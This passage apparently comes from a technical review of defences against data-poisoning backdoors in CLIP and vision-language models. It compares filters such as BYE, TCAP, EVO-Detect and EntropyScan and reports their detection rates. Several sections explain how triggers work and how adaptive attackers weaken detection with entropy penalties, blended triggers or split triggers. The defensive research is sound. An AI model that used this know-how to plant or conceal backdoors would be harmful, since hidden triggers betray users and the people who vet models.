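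Cognitive Distillation assumes that poisoned images have small masks, but on CLIP with a ResNet-50 they had large ones, so the researchers reversed the score. The reversed score reached 97.2% for the patch trigger on the ResNet-50 but only 8.4% on the vision transformer, where the score should not have been reversed.

The outlier score depends on poisoned images being rare. At 10% poisoning, a batch contains about 205 of them, which can be one another's nearest neighbours, and the AUROC fell to 63.0% with 16 neighbours. Using 256 neighbours restored it to almost 100%. At 5% poisoning, the 16-neighbour score still reached 99.9%, so poisoned images can apparently stay in a sparser region even when the batch contains others.

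Despite these high AUROCs, most of the deleted images are clean. At 0.01% poisoning, the dataset contains about 230 poisoned images. Catching 95% of them meant also flagging 0.25% of the clean images, or roughly 5,750, so only about 4% of the flagged images were poisoned. In their retraining experiments, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores on a refined version of SLOF. The patch backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. A photo-filter trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with different targets worked 15.0% of the time.

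The method probably also needs a model that has learned the trigger. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applied two distance-based scores of this kind to poisoned preference data, used to teach a model which of two answers is better. The scores came from frozen CLIP encoders that had not been trained on the suspect data, and they found only a small fraction of the poisoned samples.

### A birthday cake that acts as a trigger

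When Huang and colleagues scored the original CC3M, without adding any poison, many of the top-ranked images were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available". Others were near-copies of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake appears 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than the share needed for a deliberate attack.

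To test whether it worked as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image with the cake's caption. The pattern they found worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. When they repeated the search on a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and trained on a larger dataset, the pattern worked 98.9% of the time.

A search like this can also find patterns that exploit ordinary weaknesses in a model. Two control searches with "great white shark" as the target found patterns that worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. These results support the conclusion that the cake is an unintended backdoor, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the cake search began from a picture of the cake and the control searches began from random values. Deleting the cake images would be sensible in any case, even though they resemble the harbour watermark more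 than an attack.

### BYE: attention that collapses onto the trigger

A multimodal language model converts an image into a sequence of tokens and processes them together with the question. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 576 image tokens, one for each cell of a 24 × 24 grid. When the model starts generating an answer, its attention weights show how much each cell contributes.

Rong and colleagues fine-tuned such models on poisoned data and compared the attention for clean and triggered images. On clean images, attention was spread over the parts relevant to the question. On triggered images, it moved towards the trigger in certain layers, an effect they call attention collapse. Their filter, BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), detects this effect without clean data:

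1. Fine-tune the model on all the suspect data.
2. Run every training image and question through the model, and record the attention from the first answer token to each image token. Average it over the layer's attention heads, which are units that each distribute attention separately.
3. Compute the entropy of this attention in every layer.
4. Fit two bell curves to each layer's entropies, and keep the layers where the curves are well separated.
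5. Average each sample's entropy over those layers, fit two bell curves to the averages, and delete the samples in the lower group.
6. Fine-tune again on the remaining data.

STRIP uses the entropy of the model's predictions, but here it measures how widely the model looks across the image. If aₜ is the share of image attention that goes to token t,

H = − Σₜ aₜ ln aₜ

Attention spread evenly over all 576 tokens has an entropy of ln 576, or 6.36 nats. The trigger in these experiments is a square one sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side, so it touches at most nine tokens. Attention spread evenly over nine tokens has an entropy of 2.20 nats. In a partial collapse, with half the attention spread evenly over those nine tokens and half over the other 567, the entropy is 4.96 nats.

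For step 4, the separation index divides the distance between the centres of the two bell curves by their combined width:

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

BYE keeps a layer if this index is at least 2.0. For example, if the means are 5.8 and 4.4 and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, the index is 2.4, so BYE keeps the layer. It discards a layer with means of 5.8 and 5.4 and standard deviations of 0.3, because the index is only 0.94.

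Layer selection matters a great deal. Keeping every layer cut precision on one dataset from 98.8% to 48.1%, while a threshold of 3.0 left no layers. Rong and colleagues chose 2.0 because it gave the best F1 on that dataset, which required knowing which samples were poisoned. The choice of clustering algorithm matters much less, since K-means did about as well as the Gaussian mixture. However, a fixed cut-off of 4.5 nats gave F1 scores between 27% and 72%, so the normal level of entropy evidently varies between tasks and models.

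### What remained after filtering

The main experiments poisoned 10% of the samples by placing a black square in the centre of the image and setting the answer to "Backdoor Attack!". The ScienceQA and IconQA datasets contain multiple-choice questions, Flickr30k contains captions, and RSVQA contains questions about satellite images. The number of missed poisoned samples in the table is calculated from the reported recall.

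| Model | Dataset | Poisons missed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 33 of 621 | 97.32% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 136 of 1,000 | 87.85% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 197 of 1,000 | 82.80% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RSVQA | 6 of 1,000 | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 13 of 621 | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 90 of 1,000 | 92.13% | 6.87% |
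| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 180 of 1,000 | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| InternVL2.5 | RSVQA | 2 of 1,000 | 99.76% | 7.18% |

BYE deleted few clean samples. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, it removed 588 poisoned samples and about seven clean ones. Accuracy after retraining was 89.6%, compared with 91.7% without filtering.

With LLaVA on Flickr30k, BYE missed about 20% of the poisoned samples, leaving 197 among some 9,200, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. This is surprising because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer than half as many. The training settings differ, but the type of sample BYE missed may also matter. BYE misses samples in which the trigger attracts little attention, and those could contribute least to the backdoor. Retraining with 197 randomly chosen poisoned samples would test this.

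InternVL shows the opposite pattern on RSVQA, where BYE missed two poisoned samples and the backdoor still worked 7.2% of the time. Two samples among 9,000 seem unlikely to have taught the model the backdoor. The second fine-tuning may have started from the backdoored weights instead of the original ones, so that some of the old backdoor survived. Judged by recall alone, the filter would seem to have worked better on InternVL's RSVQA data than on LLaVA's captions.

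### Why a spread-out trigger need not lower entropy

Attention collapse makes sense for a patch, because the evidence for the malicious answer sits in a few tokens. If the trigger is a faint picture blended over the whole image, every token contains some of that evidence. Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the entropy. Let α be the share of all attention that goes to the image, s the number of tokens the trigger touches, and T the number of image tokens. In the ideal case where the model attends only to the trigger,

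H ≲ α ln(s/α) for a patch, and H ≤ α ln(T/α) for a trigger that covers the image

With α = 0.5, s = 9 and T = 576, the limits are 1.45 and 3.52 nats. The second is the highest entropy any image could reach, so a blended trigger need not reduce entropy.

This argument shows only that entropy can stay high. The Cognitive Distillation tests showed that a network may learn only part of a full-image trigger, so its attention may cover only part of the image. But even attention spread evenly over 40% of the 576 tokens has an entropy of 5.44 nats, not far below the maximum of 6.36. Clean images also fall below the maximum because the model concentrates on the relevant objects, so BYE would struggle to separate them from these poisoned images.

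Entropy can even rise, because the attention weights in the bounds above add up to α instead of 1. If the model spreads its image attention evenly and α increases from 0.3 to 0.6, H rises from 2.27 to 4.12. This could explain why Liu and colleagues report that blended triggers sometimes produced unusually high entropy, if they measured entropy the same way. Rong and colleagues describe BYE as normalising the attention before computing entropy, which would remove the effect.

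### TCAP: how attention divides between instructions, image and question

TCAP, the filter that Liu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, ignores where in the image the model looks. It measures how much attention goes to each of three parts of the input: the system text (fixed instructions and formatting tokens), the image, and the user's question. For one attention head, the share of part c is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

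α_c = Σ aᵢ, summed over the tokens i in part c

Suppose one head splits its attention on a clean sample into 0.50 for the system text, 0.35 for the image and 0.15 for the question, but on a sample with a blended trigger into 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. If the attention within the image is equally even in both samples, BYE's normalised entropy is 6.36 nats for both. TCAP can separate them because the system text's share drops from 0.50 to 0.10.

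Liu and colleagues call such changes attention allocation divergence. They found the changes in a few heads, mostly in the deeper layers. When the trigger was present, some heads moved attention from the system text to the image, and others did the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group extracts the trigger and bypasses safety rules in the system text, while the second keeps the output coherent.

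The part about safety rules is doubtful, at least for these experiments. In ScienceQA, the system prompt includes an instruction to answer with an option letter, and the poisoned answer, "Backdoor Attack!", violates it. A model might well attend less to a formatting instruction when its output won't follow it. If so, the signal could be weaker for a backdoor that produces a wrong option letter, since that answer still follows the instruction.

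TCAP starts from a model fine-tuned on the suspect data and reads the attention from the first generated token, as BYE does. It then selects the useful heads using only the system share, because the system text is the same in every sample and the attacker cannot change it. For every head in the last eight layers, TCAP fits the system shares of all samples with between one and five bell curves. A statistical criterion that penalises complexity chooses the number. TCAP sorts the curves into a minority group and a background group and calculates

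separation = 1 / (area where the two groups overlap + ε)

where ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. It keeps the ten heads with the highest values.

Each of these heads votes on every sample, marking it "poisoned" if the fitted curves give it a probability above 0.0001 of belonging to the minority group. TCAP combines the votes using the Dawid-Skene model, which statisticians developed in 1979 for human observers who make errors at different rates. The model alternates between estimating which samples are poisoned and estimating how reliable each head is.

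A made-up example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose 10% of samples are poisoned. Head A votes against 90% of poisoned samples and 1% of clean ones, while heads B and C each vote against 60% of poisoned samples and 30% of clean ones. If only B and C vote against a sample, a majority vote would delete it, but the probability that it is poisoned is only 4%. If only A votes against it, the probability is 77%. TCAP deletes samples whose probability of being poisoned is above 50%, so it would keep the first sample and delete the second.

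The calculation assumes that the heads' errors are independent. This is probably not quite true, since an unusually long question, for example, could shift attention away from the system text in many heads at once. The weighting still helped. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, F1 on a blended trigger fell from at least 95% on each of three models to between 52% and 63%. Averaging the shares over all the heads in a layer lowered F1 further, to between 15% and 43%.

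### BYE on newer models

Liu and colleagues compared BYE and TCAP on ScienceQA with five triggers and three models, again at 10% poisoning. Each cell gives BYE's F1 score, then TCAP's.

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.87% / 100% | 6.71% / 99.92% | 25.05% / 96.43% |
| Blended image | 0% / 98.34% | 2.82% / 98.85% | 15.88% / 95.04% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 9.94% / 92.11% | 7.72% / 89.74% | 9.80% / 86.81% |
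| Warp (WaNet) | 4.01% / 99.20% | 8.44% / 81.64% | 16.64% / 93.41% |
| Altered image frequencies | 9.58% / 85.24% | 9.20% / 88.23% | 17.30% / 82.93% |

Deleting half of the dataset at random would give an F1 of about 17%, so BYE was useless against every trigger except the patch. This is consistent with the entropy argument. Its failure on patches in the two newer models is more damaging, because it was designed to detect patches. Faulty reimplementation is a less likely explanation than usual, because on InternVL2.5, the only model tested in both papers, the retest gave BYE an F1 of 97.9%, slightly above the 95.1% that Rong and colleagues reported with their own patch.

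BYE failed differently on the two models. On Qwen3-VL, it caught 99.9% of the patch samples, but its precision of 14.5% implies that it deleted more than two thirds of the dataset. The poisoned samples had low entropy, but so did most of the clean ones. On LLaVA-NeXT, it caught 7.4% of the poison with a precision of 6.1%, which is worse than deleting samples at random. Liu and colleagues conclude that recent models do not necessarily focus on a patch the way older ones did.

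A wrong split can be worse than no filter. With the blended trigger on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE's precision was 1.57% and its recall 14.3%, which implies that it deleted almost all of the roughly 5,600 clean samples and kept more than 500 of the 621 poisoned ones. The next round of training therefore used almost only poisoned samples, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy on clean questions and a 100% attack success rate.

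### How far TCAP's own results go

TCAP did best on patch and blended-image triggers. After it filtered blended triggers from five datasets, the attack success rate was at most 6.2% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, where TCAP missed about 44 poisoned samples and the attack still succeeded 15.6% of the time. TCAP also worked on text triggers without any changes. F1 was 100% on all three models when the trigger was "Hello!" added before the question. When the trigger was a grammatical template, F1 was between 87.6% and 99.9%, and the attack still succeeded 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5.

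The sinusoidal pattern, a faint wave of light and dark stripes, was harder to detect, and TCAP caught between 78% and 85% of those samples. Its lowest recall for any visual trigger was 70.2%, for the warp on LLaVA-NeXT, which left about 185 poisoned samples in the training set. Liu and colleagues do not give attack success rates for the sinusoidal, warp or frequency triggers after filtering, and given BYE's uneven results, recall alone cannot show whether these filtered models were safe.

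TCAP's settings also matter more for the harder triggers. These are its F1 scores on LLaVA-NeXT as the number of voting heads changes:

| Heads used | Patch | Blended image | Sinusoidal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.27% | 81.38% | 1.43% |
| 6 | 93.16% | 92.21% | 1.43% |
| 8 | 99.27% | 98.60% | 62.10% |
| 10 | 99.27% | 98.85% | 89.74% |
| 12 | 99.27% | 98.60% | 79.66% |
| 14 | 99.27% | 94.18% | 77.09% |

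Searching all layers instead of the last eight reduced the F1 for the sinusoidal pattern to 13.7%, while searching only the last two reduced the F1 for the patch to 0.2%. A defender without labels couldn't tune either setting this way. The same TCAP defaults worked reasonably well on three models and five datasets, but a new model with a different number of layers or heads might need other values, and the method wouldn't warn the defender if it did.

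The main tests used 10% poisoning, and the lowest rate in the paper is 5%. At 5%, TCAP still detected the patch perfectly, but its precision for the sinusoidal pattern fell to 81.2%, from 98.8% at 10%, which means it flagged about 1% of the clean samples. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same at 1% poisoning, precision would be about 45%. They might not, because ScienceQA would then contain only 62 poisoned samples, perhaps too few to form their own bell curve.

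The most serious weakness in the tests of both filters is that all the poisoned samples shared the same target text, as in the GradSentry tests. A defender could find them by counting repeats or, in a multiple-choice dataset, by looking for answers that are not an option letter. Tests with more realistic targets, such as a wrong but plausible answer that differs from image to image, would show whether attention reveals the trigger or only that the model is about to write an out-of-place phrase.

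### Unpoisoned data and adaptive attackers

Neither paper tests its filter on an unpoisoned dataset. This is a large gap, because a provider that filters every customer's upload would mostly be filtering clean data. Both methods could have a version of the forced split that affected activation clustering. BYE's layer threshold offers some protection, since a clean dataset might have no layer with two well-separated groups. But a clean dataset that mixes diagrams with photographs could have two such groups, and BYE would then delete the one with lower entropy. TCAP can fit a head with a single bell curve, which also helps, but it selects the ten best-separated heads even if their separation is poor.

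Rong and colleagues tested what they call a potential adaptive attack, which places several patches in each image to divide the model's attention. BYE's F1 fell from 96.7% to 83.4%, but attack success after filtering was only 1.2%. A stronger attacker would use a trigger with no local patches, and BYE failed against such triggers in the retest. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about TCAP.

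*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a related defence, CleanSight, which uses attention to detect and suppress triggers at run time. The paper tests CleanSight against three attackers who knew the method and trained the model to hide the signal. One attacker's training lowered the patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 88.4% even without the defence, and CleanSight still reduced it to nearly zero. Another forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image, but this failed too. The paper argues that a backdoor has to redirect attention to work, so it can't hide the redirection completely.

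That is encouraging, but those attackers controlled the training loss, and the defence screened live inputs. A customer who only uploads data could instead, for example, write malicious answers in the expected format or add cover samples like those in TaCT. How well TCAP would work against either is an open question.

### Triggers divided between image and text

An attacker can also split the trigger so that the backdoor activates only when a visual pattern and a phrase appear together. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested BYE and TCAP on such attacks. The average attack success rate was 81.3% after filtering with BYE, 71.8% with TCAP, and 5.2% with EVO-Detect, the paper's own filter.

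EVO-Detect follows the first five steps of the answer instead of looking only at the first. It tracks how attention in the last layer changes, and it also removes the image or the text and measures how far the prediction for the next token moves. The contribution gap is

g = (distance between the full and image-only predictions) − (distance between the full and text-only predictions)

If a trigger in the image determines the answer, the image alone produces nearly the same prediction as the full input, while the text alone does not. For example, the image-only prediction might be at a distance of 0.05 from the full prediction and the text-only prediction at 0.80, which gives a gap of −0.75. For an ordinary question that needs both the image and the text, the distances might be 0.60 and 0.50, which gives a gap of 0.10. Trap on Text relies on a similar effect when it scrambles the question.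 If the trigger is split between the image and the text, removing either part disables the backdoor, so both distances can be large and the gap small. For this case, EVO-Detect also measures how the image and text interact.

The paper attributes the failure of single-modality detectors to the backdoor staying dormant unless both triggers are present. This explains why a run-time check that examines one trigger at a time would fail, but not why a training-set filter would, because the poisoned training samples contain both triggers. TCAP's poor result therefore needs another explanation. The two triggers may shift attention in different directions and leave the system share almost unchanged, or TCAP's default settings may not have suited the models.

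The comparison is also uneven because the methods require different data. EVO-Detect, which its paper calls unsupervised, uses a small set of clean samples to define normal behaviour and a set of harmless but disturbed samples to set its threshold. BYE and TCAP use neither set. *TraceGuard* (2026) stays closer to the original task by filtering multimodal data before the model is trained. It ranks the samples by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which samples to delete and how many, without requiring the poisoning rate.

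### Attention in finished models

Attention can also help a defender who receives a finished model but no training data. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs 200 clean images through a suspect model and the developer's official version. It measures the entropy of each model's attention to the image and uses the difference between the two to decide whether the suspect model is backdoored. On 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, it caught 97.3% of the backdoored ones with no false alarms.

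EntropyScan's signal was strongest in the first layer and faded with depth, whereas TCAP has to use the last eight layers. These findings are compatible because EntropyScan compares two models on clean images, while TCAP compares clean and triggered samples within one model. Fine-tuning on poisoned data may disturb how the early layers process an image, while the malicious answer forms in later layers. The entropy difference does not seem to extend to text models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured average attention entropy on clean text and found no consistent difference between clean and backdoored models.

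Ge and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds a training penalty to keep the model's first-layer entropy normal. With the strongest penalty tested, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, just above the 0.8 threshold for reporting a backdoor. The attack still worked 70.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% without the penalty. They take this as evidence of resilience, but the attack lost little effectiveness, and a slightly heavier penalty might push the AUROC below the threshold.

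*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It adds noise to 100 clean images and amplifies the outputs that the model predicts more strongly from the noisy versions than from the originals. A clean model then names many different objects that aren't in the images, while a backdoored one repeatedly produces the target word. The method detected backdoored models with over 90% accuracy, but setting its threshold requires a model known to have a backdoor. *HalluProbe* notes that, like earlier work including BYE and TCAP, it focuses on attacks that change the answer. A clean-label attack leaves the answer correct, so attention may have no out-of-place phrase to reveal.
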